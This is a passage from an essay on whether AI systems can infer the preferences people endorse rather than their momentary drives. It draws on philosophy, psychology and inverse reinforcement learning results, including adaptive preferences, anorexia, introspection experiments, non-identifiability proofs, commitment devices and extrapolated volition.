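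The philosopher Nomy Arpaly goes further in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000). In her example, Emily believes she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, but she becomes restless and sad. The research does not use her talents, and the people who thrive in the programme are very unlike her. These are good reasons to leave, and they cause her unhappiness, but she never recognises them as reasons. One day she quits on impulse, calls herself lazy, and feels relieved. Arpaly argues that Emily acted more rationally than she would have by following her best judgement.

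Arpaly makes a similar case for Huck, who has spent many days with Jim and repeatedly noticed that Jim is a person like himself. Philosophers disagree about whether Huck deserves praise. James Montmarquet argues that he does not, because he never believed that he should help Jim, but *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that view. For an AI trying to learn what people value, it matters more that Huck's reluctance and Emily's sadness were responses to something real. It would have been better for an assistant to ask Emily when she last enjoyed her work than to take her at her word, block her distractions and keep her in the laboratory.

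### Preferences that fit the options

Emily had other options but failed to see why she should take them. Some people approve of their lives because they have never had much else to choose from. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the political theorist Jon Elster, is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he would not like them anyway. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, to spare him frustration. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as a Stoic might, knowing the reason for doing so.

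Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. Amartya Sen reported a starker example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In a survey near Calcutta the year after the Bengal famine of 1943, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. Sen did not believe the widows were really so much healthier; they seem to have expected less for themselves.

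A system that asked these widows what they wanted would have concluded that they needed little help. Their hunger and pain might have been better evidence of their needs. Here again, a bodily drive may reflect a person's interests better than what she says about her life.

However, people often adjust their wants sensibly. A footballer who injures his knee at thirty may lose interest in playing and come to love coaching. His love of coaching still counts, even though he would not have it if his knee were sound. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. He does not require the person to have actually reflected on it, since people rarely examine preferences that cause them no trouble.

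Bruckner's test works well for the footballer, who knows what playing was like and can say what he enjoys about coaching. It is less reliable for a woman who has believed since childhood that women deserve less than men. If she reflects on her low wage, she will judge it by that belief and may approve of it. Frankfurt would not discount her approval because of its history, since he thinks that what counts is a person's present effort to define herself and "not the story of how we came to be in the situation". But we can use that history to work out where to look for a mistake. Somebody could show her what men earn for the same work, introduce her to women who have asked for equal pay, and make sure that she would not lose her job for asking. If she then changed her mind, her earlier approval had depended on her circumstances.

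Nussbaum avoids relying on approval by listing opportunities that every person should have, such as the opportunity to be well nourished, without requiring anyone to use them. Someone with plenty of food can fast, and someone who could have a sexual relationship can choose celibacy. On her approach, an AI should worry more about a monk who cannot leave his monastery than about one who could leave but stays. The AI could help widen a person's choices without first deciding which preferences are truly hers.

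### When illness sustains the endorsement

A person can have information and options and still endorse something that is killing her. People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat despite serious danger to their health, and many approve of doing so at least some of the time.

Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006), in *Competence to Make Treatment Decisions in Anorexia Nervosa*, interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21. The patients generally did well on a standard test of understanding and reasoning about treatment, and they knew the illness could be fatal. But some said that being thin mattered more to them than staying alive. The researchers suggested that anorexia can change what a person values while leaving her able to reason, so a test that measures only reasoning may miss the problem.

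Some of these patients did not fully endorse their restriction. *Anorexia Nervosa and the Language of Authenticity* (2011), by Hope, Tan and colleagues, draws on interviews with 29 young women with the illness. Many distinguished between the anorexia and their real selves, and some described a struggle between the two. Others felt that the illness had become part of who they were. A system that asked one of these women about her values on a single day might learn about only one side of the struggle.

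Treatment often changes what people think. Guarda and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission in Patients Hospitalized for Eating Disorders*, surveyed 139 patients when they entered hospital and again two weeks later. Of the 46 who at first did not think they needed to be there, 20 had changed their minds by the second survey. Some of the 20 may have said so to please the staff. The other 26 had not changed their minds, but two weeks is short for an illness that often lasts years. Eddy and colleagues (2017) followed women who had sought treatment for eating disorders and found that about 31 per cent of those with anorexia had recovered after nine years and about 63 per cent after twenty-two.

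The woman approved of her own state both when she was ill and after she recovered, but there are reasons to trust her later judgement more. One reason is that starvation affects how people think and feel, so the illness was impairing her earlier judgement. After recovering, she also remembers both conditions. And recovery changes much more than her opinion about food, since she can again care about friends, work and a future that the illness had crowded out.

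We should still be careful with this answer, because conditioning like that in *Brave New World* could also make people grateful for it. A person's later approval is better evidence if the treatment restored her ability to think and choose than if it was designed to produce that approval.

An AI should not help the girl in the online group resist her hunger, even if she sincerely says she wants that help. Her hunger is a sign of what her body needs, and her approval of resisting it may be a symptom of illness. The AI could instead help her talk to someone she trusts and to a doctor, and take an interest in the other things she cares about.

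### When people explain their preferences

Healthy people with good information can also be poor judges of what they like. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams. Trained tasters for the magazine Consumer Reports had ranked them 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Before rating the jams, about half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major.

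The average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 among those who had not analysed their reasons, but only 0.11 among those who had. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people do not fully know why they like a jam, so when asked why, they mention whatever comes to mind and is easy to put into words. A student might write that one jam is lumpy and then rate it lower for that reason, even though the lumps had hardly affected how much she enjoyed it.

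The experts are an odd standard, since a student who loves a jam the experts dislike has made no mistake. In *Introspecting about Reasons can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better standard, which was how satisfied students were with their own choices. They asked some students to explain what they liked and disliked about each of several posters, then let all the students choose one to take home. The students who had given reasons chose differently from the others and were less satisfied with their posters when the researchers telephoned some weeks later.

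Later research has found that the effect depends on the task. In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at an intuitive judgement about advertisements but better at an analytical estimate. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested a stronger claim, that people make better complex choices when distracted than when they deliberate, and found no advantage for distraction among 399 participants. So the jam study is a reason to distrust hurried explanations of taste, but not to discourage people from thinking about whether to marry or have an operation.

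People may also explain a preference that they never had. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) invited supermarket shoppers to taste two jams and choose one. In some trials, they then secretly switched the jams before giving the shopper another taste and asking why they had chosen it. They did the same with the smell of tea. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Many people described what they liked about the jam they had just turned down.

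This is a problem for Watson's account, in which a person's values are what she would say they are in a calm and honest moment. The shoppers were presumably calm and honest. An assistant that asked its user to justify every preference might get reasons she invented on the spot, and might then hold her to them. It would do better to let her try things, ask how she liked them, and ask for reasons mainly when the decision depends on facts she can check.

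### Different reflections by the same person

Some philosophers define a person's good as what she would want after unlimited reflection with all the relevant facts, and coherent extrapolated volition relies on a similar idea. This might avoid the problems with hurried introspection, but David Sobel raised another difficulty in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives fairly, a person would need to know what it is like to live each one. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish is not knowing much about other ways of life, so someone who has already lived as a banker in New York cannot have that experience.

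If she lived each life in turn, the first would affect how she experienced the second, so the order would matter. Even if she forgot each life before starting the next, she would have to remember them all at the end to compare them, and her reactions might depend on which life she remembered first.

The result of ordinary reflection also depends on the order of a person's experiences. Imagine a graduate who rates teaching and farming at 5 out of 10 each. A year at either job would raise her rating of it by 2, because she would become good at it and make friends there. She won't leave a job that she rates at least 2 points above the other, so she will stay in whichever job she tries first, which she will then rate 7. Either way, she can give good reasons for her choice, and it doesn't rest on a mistake.

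The time of day can matter as well. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) cites an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose between an apple and a chocolate bar to receive a week later. Their choices depended on whether the researchers asked early or late in the afternoon. Watson noticed that a desire can similarly affect a person's judgement, making its object seem worthwhile only while the desire lasts.

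Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argues that taking in so much information would greatly change a person. Her new character would affect how she reacted to what she knew, and the original person might reasonably ask why the changed person's preferences should determine what is good for her. If a shy man who loves his quiet village absorbed the experience of a thousand adventurous lives, he might come to find the village dull, but that would be weak evidence that he should move as the man he is now.

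The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses these problems in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He is sympathetic to the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. But there are many ways to idealise someone, and they may lead to different values. People could ask which method they would prefer on reflection, but they would need a method of reflection to find out. Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide some things for themselves, whatever the facts about their hypothetical selves.

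Some conclusions are still better than others. If the dieter learns that her diet is thinning her bones, she will probably give it up whether she learns this in the morning or the evening, and whether or not she has read any philosophy. When different ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusion, a helper can be fairly confident in it. In the graduate's case, an AI that knew both jobs would suit her should tell her so, and should avoid choosing her career by deciding which one she hears about first.

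### Whether a rational person lies underneath

Economists have had a similar argument. Many judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, but behavioural research has shown that these preferences are often inconsistent. Some economists therefore try to work out what a person would prefer if she made no errors, an approach others call *preference purification*.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden objected to this in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). As Beck explains, they argued that purification makes sense only if each person contains an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. No plausible psychological theory supports the existence of such an agent. They compared purification to the way an economist tidies data to fit a model, for example by giving a single address to a jobseeker who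 has two homes. This may be harmless for predicting unemployment, but when the aim is to find out what is good for somebody, it replaces her standards with the economist's.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied with the example of a woman who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. It seems obvious that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, and we can say this without imagining a second woman inside her.

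Beck tries to explain how Hausman could be right. He defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes fit together rationally but otherwise differed as little as possible from her actual ones. He uses a rule from the philosopher John Broome. If the woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes that the choice is up to her, then rationality requires her to intend to choose the fruit. If she intends to choose the cake, she breaks the rule, and replacing that intention makes her consistent without anyone having to find a hidden agent.

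However, she could also become consistent by giving up her intention to stay healthy. Either change alters one intention, so neither resulting version of her is obviously closer to who she is now. Beck suggests choosing between them using the common knowledge that good health is usually good for people. He treats preferences as evidence of what is good for someone and adopts three conditions from Hausman and Michael McPherson for relying on them. The preferences should concern the person's own welfare, rest on the relevant facts, and be free of rational flaws such as inconsistency. If a woman's preference for a great deal of cake met all three conditions, Beck would give it more weight than the general truth about health.

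The first of two further difficulties with Beck's account is that some attitudes matter more to a person than others. Someone might have three passing desires that fit together and two deep values that conflict with them. Counting attitudes would favour the desires. Beck answers that rationality usually lets people trade off only attitudes of the same type, so a passing desire would not normally put a deep value at risk. But in the cake example, an intention about dessert puts the woman's intention to stay healthy at risk, and Beck needs outside knowledge to protect it.

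Her preferences may also change while we are trying to work them out. If she eats the cake and stops caring about her health, her preferences become consistent without any help, and the best evidence then suggests that cake is good for her. Stanovich's smoker could likewise end his conflict by becoming a contented smoker. Beck accepts this result and says that his account alone cannot settle whether to act before she changes.

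Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden were therefore right that a person may have no complete set of preferences hidden beneath her errors. Beck shows that it still makes sense to talk about correcting her mistakes, but his method sometimes allows several corrections, and choosing between them requires a judgement about what is good for her. An AI that told her the result was what she "really" wanted would hide that judgement from her.

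### When endorsement deserves weight

Premise 3 is too strong if it means that an endorsed preference always represents a person better than a drive does. It is more plausible as a claim about endorsements that meet certain conditions:

1. The person knows the facts that matter and has real alternatives.
2. She reaches the same view at different times and when the question comes in a different form.
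3. Illness, intoxication or fear is not keeping the view in place.
4. She has considered what any persistent feeling against it might be responding to.
5. Where possible, she has some experience of living by it.

Few preferences will fully meet all of these conditions, and a helper should apply them more strictly when a mistake would be harder to undo. A helper doesn't need to examine someone's wish to try a vegetarian diet for a month. The conditions concern only how well an endorsement represents the person who has it. A preference to harm other people could meet all of them, and an AI should still refuse to serve it.

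Suppose a woman of 26 plans to take permanent vows as a nun. She has a job she could go back to, her parents would welcome her home, and she has lived happily in the convent for three years. But she feels sad whenever she holds her sister's baby. Her sadness might mean that she is making a mistake, or it might be what anyone would feel when giving up something good. A friend could suggest that she wait another year and spend some of it with her sister's family. If she then still wants to take the vows, despite still feeling sad, her decision is a better guide to her values than her sadness is. The friend should help her keep her vows, and should not be surprised if she still misses the baby.

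## Inferring endorsed preferences from behaviour

Premise 4 is that a learning system can identify an endorsed preference from the evidence available to it. Whether it can depends on what that evidence includes and on what the system assumes about how people get from wanting something to doing it. The friend of the woman who plans to become a nun can ask how she feels about her sister's baby, and can wait a year for the answer. An AI system often has much less evidence, perhaps only a list of what its user bought, watched and did.

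### One choice, four explanations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works back from a person's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Most methods make the noisy-pursuit assumption introduced with the assistance game, usually in the form of the noisy-choice rule

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*R*(*a*))

Here P(*a*) is the probability that the person picks option *a*, *R*(*a*) is the reward she gets from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. If β is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the best option.

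Suppose a system observes only that a woman had sex with contraception one evening, when she could also have had unprotected sex or no sex. It starts by assigning equal probability to three things she might want, and sets β to 2.

| What she wants | Reward: contraception, unprotected, no sex | Probability of choosing contraception | Posterior after one choice | Posterior after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
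| Fitness | 0, 1, 0 | 0.11 | 0.07 | Under 0.0001 |
| Sexual satisfaction alone | 1, 1, 0 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Sex without children, on reflection | 1, −1, 0 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

In the last row, the three options get weights of e² = 7.39, e⁻² = 0.14 and e⁰ = 1, so the probability that she uses contraception is 7.39/8.52, or 0.87. Bayes' rule then weights each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what she did. With equal starting probabilities, the probability of the endorsed wish for sex without children becomes 0.87/(0.11 + 0.47 + 0.87) = 0.60.

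After five such evenings, the system assigns a very low probability to the hypothesis that she is trying to maximise her fitness. The probability should fall less if she has a contraceptive implant, because the five evenings reflect one decision that she made at a clinic, perhaps years ago. But even one deliberate choice is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

The table leaves out a fourth possibility. She may have the ordinary sexual drive plus an unexamined aversion to the burden of children, and take the pill because she dreads broken nights. Her rewards are then 1, −1 and 0, the same as for the woman who has reflected. If the system starts with all four hypotheses equally likely, it gives each of these two a probability of about 0.49 after five evenings, and neither can rise above one half. Her choices can therefore rule out the fitness hypothesis without showing that she endorses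 anything.

Watching her in a new situation might reveal more about what she dislikes. If her employer offered a free night nurse and she stopped taking the pill, broken nights were probably what had put her off having a baby. But a woman who had carefully weighed the broken nights might also stop taking it for the same reason.

### Why more observation does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't work out what a person wants from her behaviour alone, even with perfect knowledge of what she would do in every situation. They separate her reward function from her *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour, with all her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

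Take a dieter who refuses biscuits all day, eats six at ten o'clock at night, and says afterwards that he wishes he hadn't. All of these accounts fit him:

| What he wants | How he turns it into action |
|---|---|
| Good health, and to a lesser extent biscuits | Sensibly by day and impatiently at night |
| To do exactly what he does at each moment, including complaining afterwards | Perfectly |
| Nothing | He would do the same things whatever he wanted |
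| To avoid everything he does | Perversely, always choosing what he wants least |
| Bad health, and to a lesser extent no biscuits | By the planner in the top row, with every goal reversed |

Each account predicts every biscuit he eats, but they imply very different ways of helping him. A system that accepted the top row might suggest keeping biscuits out of the house. One that assumed he was planning perfectly would keep the tin full, and one that accepted the bottom row would try to make him ill.

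Armstrong and Mindermann found that the stranger accounts are almost as simple as any account can be, although most people would throw them out as needlessly complicated. Their measure of an account's complexity was the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding one short instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, turns any account into a description of the dieter's behaviour, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest such description. The account on which he plans perfectly is barely longer than that. It needs only the description, a rule that gives him a reward of 1 for doing what it describes and 0 for anything else, and an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. The accounts on which he wants nothing, or always does what he wants least, are about as short.

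The sensible account of the dieter's behaviour probably needs a much longer program, because it has to specify how much more impatient he is at ten than at nine, and whether chocolate tempts him more than cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but do not prove it, and program length depends partly on the programming language. They have a firmer result that reversing both the goals and the planner adds only a few characters, so wanting good health and wanting bad health are about equally simple explanations. A system therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine which of them the dieter wants.

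Yet his friends can easily see that he wants to be healthy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what it is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. A designer has to supply them, so she faces the dispute over premise 3 again when she chooses which to use. Her choice can determine what the system infers. It will infer that the dieter values his health if she treats his impatience at night as a mistake, but that he values biscuits if she treats his restraint during the day as mere fear of his colleagues' opinion.

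Evidence about how a person reached a decision can help show what they wanted. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice stays in with a very strong poker hand, although Bob is betting as if his were stronger. If she was judging by the odds on the cards, she expected to win and presumably wanted the money. If she was judging by Bob's confidence, she expected to lose and may have wanted to flatter him. Someone who could follow her reasoning, and understood what each step referred to, would know which explanation was right. That is hard to do with a human brain. The scans of dieters described earlier did not show which consideration the dieter approved of.

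### Building mistakes into the model

A designer who has to make assumptions can at least make realistic ones. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled people who have false beliefs and who discount the future as Ainslie described, giving extra weight to nearby rewards. In one example, Alice walks through a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop just before she gets there, and goes in.

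Her route is a poor one if she only wanted a doughnut, because the other branch was closer to where she started. It makes sense if she was heading for the café and did not foresee how tempting the doughnuts would be from a few steps away. Economists call such a person *naive*. Beth is *sophisticated*, meaning she predicts her own weakness, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. A system that models only tastes and random error would have to attribute Beth's detour to a love of walking or to chance.

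In one test, a character took three walks, eating at the doughnut shop on two of them and at the café on the other. A model that did not allow for impatience inferred that she preferred the doughnut shop. The model of Evans and colleagues, which did, gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 people who saw the same walks also thought she preferred it.

That is close to an even split, and the researchers compared their model with human opinion only because an imaginary walker has no real preference to check. They say finding a better standard is a priority. Viewers also explained the walks differently when they weren't told what the character knew. Many suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer branch or preferred the other one, and temptation was a less common explanation. A system without information about what its user knows could easily misclassify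 a choice made in ignorance as weakness.

The model also assumes that a person really prefers whatever she would choose if she didn't discount the future. That seems right for someone tempted by doughnuts. But a system with the same assumption might infer that Ainslie's miser really prefers saving his money to buying the winter coat he wishes for, because the coat would give him pleasure sooner than the savings would.

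Even a correct model of someone's impatience may not be enough to determine her preferences. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, an observer who knows exactly how a person plans can still assume that she gets a bonus for entering a situation and loses it when she leaves, and predict the same behaviour. This does little harm if her plans are consistent over time, since her best plan stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that it matters a great deal for people who discount as Ainslie described. In general, no amount of data on their behaviour in a given setting reveals what they would do without the inconsistency.

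An example adapted from theirs shows why. A woman values a cost or benefit *t* steps away at 1/(1 + *t*) of its full value. Joining a gym costs her 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. After joining, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

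Her neighbour likes being a member. Joining is worth 1 to her, and exercising is worth −1 and would bring her no later benefit. She joins too, without planning to exercise, and once she has joined she values exercising at −1, just as the first woman does. The two women put the same value on every option when they choose, so under the noisy-choice rule they choose a lower-valued option equally often. But without discounting, the woman who wants to be fit would gain 13 from joining and exercising, while her neighbour would gain nothing from doing both and would do better to join and not exercise. An assistant ought to encourage the first woman to exercise and leave her neighbour alone, but it could never work out which woman is which from the gym's attendance records.

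To tell the woman who wants to be fit from her neighbour, the AI would have to observe them in a different situation. If the benefits of exercise were immediate, she would value it at 14 and go, and her neighbour would still stay at home. But nobody can make the benefits immediate, so the AI can't observe that choice.

Researchers have also modelled other limits on how people decide. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of steps people look ahead vary with the situation. It used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated motorway. The model correctly predicted the next action 65 per cent of the time for crossing and 72 per cent for driving, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*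 (2025) similarly models limits on attention. These limits matter for inferring preferences because a shopper may leave out lentils because they didn't notice them, not because they didn't want them.

A model can predict people's behaviour better without describing what they want any better. Kim and colleagues' method made much more accurate predictions than the standard method, but the rewards it inferred were consistent with the standard method's. Evans and colleagues give the example of a man who smokes every day and wishes he could stop. A model might predict every cigarette he smokes and still be wrong about what he values.

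A simpler approach is to trust some choices less than others. Developers train language models partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and these judgements can be biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β to allow for this. It criticises methods that lower β for every judgement made where a bias is common, because they also discount the people who avoided the bias. In the contraception example, suppose the woman had been drinking and the system lowered β from 2 to 0.5. If the system compared the endorsed wish only with fitness and sexual satisfaction, one choice would raise the wish's probability to 0.44 instead of 0.60. This caution is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which choices deserve less trust, which is another normative assumption.

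### People who are still learning, or misjudge what happens

People sometimes choose badly because they have not yet found out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. A system that assumes only that her choices get close to the best on average over time can learn which option she likes best by predicting that she will prefer whatever she chose last. But they prove that under this assumption no method can reliably learn *how much* more she likes it than the rest.

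An assistant that has to make trade-offs needs to know how much a person prefers one option to another. A woman may like thrillers slightly more than documentaries, or she may hate documentaries, and the assistant should refuse her husband's suggestion to watch a documentary only if she hates them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a system can recover the relative values if it makes a stronger assumption, that she follows the noisy-choice rule and that her estimates of what she likes converge on the truth. That would be a bad assumption about someone who settles into a habit she regrets.

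Other people never learn, because they misjudge how things turned out. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that an observer may be unable to detect this from actions alone. Suppose a man recognises 90 per cent of good meals as good but also counts 30 per cent of bad meals as good. If the Italian restaurant in his town serves a good meal 80 per cent of the time and the Greek one 40 per cent, he will think 78 per cent of the Italian meals and 54 per cent of the Greek ones are good. He will divide his evenings between the two just as an accurate judge would in a town where those were the true rates. Watching where he eats, for however long, will therefore not change an observer's estimate of the probability that he is biased.

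Biechy and colleagues found a way around this for *confirmation bias*, in which the more strongly a person believes in something, the more readily he discounts bad results. The observer arranges a run of failures at the restaurant. An unbiased person stops going, while a biased person with a strong enough prior belief in the restaurant explains the failures away and keeps going back. This test can fail for someone like the man in the example, whose errors don't depend on what he expects. It would also be an odd way to treat a user, although Biechy and colleagues describe gentler versions that never force his choice. Nobody has yet established whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias.

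### What a commitment proves

Bayes' rule shows how much a commitment device proves. Call someone *conflicted* if she endorses a goal and expects an appetite to get in its way. Then

odds that she is conflicted, after she commits = odds before × P(commits | conflicted) / P(commits | not conflicted)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, and a commitment is weak evidence when this ratio is close to 1. *Appointments* (2021) reports on a programme that offered men a commitment device for getting an HIV test. About 51 per cent of them wanted one, but only 41 per cent of those who signed up visited a clinic. If half the men were conflicted, and 60 per cent of these wanted the device compared with 42 per cent of the others, 51 per cent would want it overall, as in the study. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.60/0.42, or 1.43, and learning that a man wanted the device would raise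 the probability that he was conflicted from 50 to only 59 per cent.

A contract that few people accept can be much more informative. Only 11 per cent of the smokers in the Philippines accepted the offer to stake their own money on quitting. If half of the smokers were conflicted, and 20 per cent of these accepted compared with 2 per cent of the rest, then accepting would raise the probability that a smoker is conflicted from 50 to 91 per cent. Refusing would lower it only to 45 per cent, because most conflicted smokers would also have refused.

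Nobody has measured these likelihoods directly. In the gym experiment, many people signed contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less, which suggests that unconflicted people often commit when the offer seems free.

The theory of commitment suggests a stricter test, which is whether someone will pay to make her own options strictly worse. According to *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), someone who expects to be consistent never will, but someone who expects to lack self-control sometimes will. She may even welcome a tax on finishing a task, because it will stop her from settling for a poor result too early. If she understands the offer and still pays for it, she probably expects a conflict with her later self. But the test would miss naive people, who have such a conflict and don't expect it. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) cites evidence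 that the people whose preferences are least consistent over time are also the least likely to ask for a commitment. A system that looked for conflict by counting commitments would tend to overlook the people who have the most trouble with it.

An AI could learn more by offering people an alternative. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes letting people choose between paying to bind themselves and paying to keep their options open. People have a reason to bind themselves if they foresee temptation, and to stay flexible if they expect to learn something new. If a man offered both pays to lock away his cigarettes, that is stronger evidence that he wants to be bound than if he had been offered only the lock, though he may not have thought carefully about the choice.

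### Asking people

One can also ask people which of their preferences they endorse. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) argues that the behavioural signals recommendation algorithms use are uninformative about second-order desires. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She goes to work every day, which gives no sign that she would rather want something else.

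Brown adds that her frustration may have arisen only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. She came to endorse a wish to paint by thinking about the question. If so, an observer who had known everything about her the day before could not have found that preference, because she did not have it yet. It might still be a good one, which she would keep after trying to paint for a year. But the person who asks the question has some influence over the answer, as an assistant would if it asked a childless woman every month whether she was sure about not wanting a baby.

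People know things about themselves that their records leave out. The film website MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 551 of these guesses about films that members later rated. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.59 for the best methods the researchers trained on other ratings. Adding a member's guess to all the other information reduced the average squared error by 26 per cent.

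Members ignored 98.8 per cent of the requests, so a system that relies on asking will have to ask sparingly. Those who answered were predicting what they would enjoy, and a man can correctly predict that he will love watching a third hour of car chases and still wish he spent his evenings differently.

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues give a related example in *Human bias in algorithm design*. Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films they think they should watch, then stream the lowbrow ones they want when they sit down. Morewedge and colleagues think designers rely too much on behaviour, but they don't recommend replacing it with what people say, because people often can't explain their own preferences. They suggest comparing the two to find where they differ. A system can then examine those cases more closely, though the watch list may be the mistake, since people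 may add a film just because they like the idea of being someone who watches it.

The likelihood ratio applies to statements as well. The system starts by giving equal probability to two explanations of why the woman takes the pill: an endorsed wish for sex without children, and an unreflective aversion to the burden of having them. It asks for her reasons twice, a month apart. Suppose 80 per cent of women who had reflected would give the same reasons both times, and so would 40 per cent of women who had not, since people are good at inventing reasons and remembering them. If her answers are consistent, the probability that she has reflected rises from one half to two thirds. Her answers are only modest evidence, but they help distinguish the two explanations, which observing her behaviour on any number of evenings could not do.

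The system would learn more by checking whether her preference depends on the reasons she gives. She might say she is afraid of passing on an illness that killed her father, and a genetic test might then find that she doesn't carry it. If she begins to reconsider, her preference was responding to that reason. If she immediately gives another reason, and then another when that one fails, an aversion is more likely. Telling her the result is an intervention, like the run of failures that Biechy and colleagues propose, but it uses true information that she would probably want anyway.

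### Regret and overlapping evidence

Regret can help an AI system infer whether a dieter endorses what he eats. If he is sorry every morning about the biscuits he ate at night, it is harder to believe that he endorses eating them. But a woman who grew up thinking it greedy to enjoy food would be sorry too, so the system has to find out what the regret is about. If the dieter says that the biscuits raised his blood sugar, he can check, and he may stop regretting them if his readings are normal.

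Regret also comes only after a choice is made. A system can learn from someone's regret over six biscuits with little harm, but it shouldn't wait to see whether someone regrets a sterilisation. For decisions that are hard to reverse, it can look at people who made similar choices, as long as it allows for the possibility that they differ from its user. When a choice is easy to reverse, it can suggest a trial. Morewedge and colleagues describe an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards they used the site 22 per cent less than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit. The trial let them compare life with and without Facebook, which they could not have done from their earlier behaviour alone.

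Finally, a system might combine all its evidence. Suppose the dieter says he wants to stop snacking, signs a contract to stop, and regrets each lapse. Suppose also that each of these three things is three times as likely if he endorses his diet as if he doesn't. Starting from even odds, the system would multiply 3 by 3 by 3 and conclude that the odds are 27 to 1 that he endorses it, a probability of 96 per cent.

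That calculation treats the three pieces of evidence as independent. If he said it, signed it and felt ashamed all because his friends admire discipline, the three together may be worth little more than one. The odds would be nearer 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. More evidence of the same kind would hardly change them, so the system should look for behaviour that his friends' opinion would not explain. For example, he might have kept to his diet for a month on his own in a city where nobody knew him, or stopped as soon as his doctor told him he was healthy and not minded who heard about it.

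## Systems and proposals that aim at endorsed preferences

Suppose a system has good evidence that a dieter endorses his diet, and one night he asks it to order him a cheesecake. It could order the cake, remind him of the diet or refuse, and a designer who wanted it to serve the dieter's endorsed preferences might defend any of these. Researchers have proposed several targets for such systems that would lead to different choices here, and a few have built systems and tested them with people.

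### Extrapolated volition and other targets

The most ambitious proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagined a very powerful AI that would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this can give Fred what he wants by handing him box B, even though he asked for box A.

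Fred lacks only one fact. The dieter needs more extrapolation, because he wishes he were a person who cared less about cake. An AI that worked out what such a person would want would probably follow his judgement rather than his hunger. But it would also imagine him with more knowledge and more time to think, and he might then decide that the diet was a mistake. Arpaly's unhappy chemistry student would presumably have realised why she was sad. Extrapolation can therefore favour a drive or a judgement, depending on what the person would conclude.

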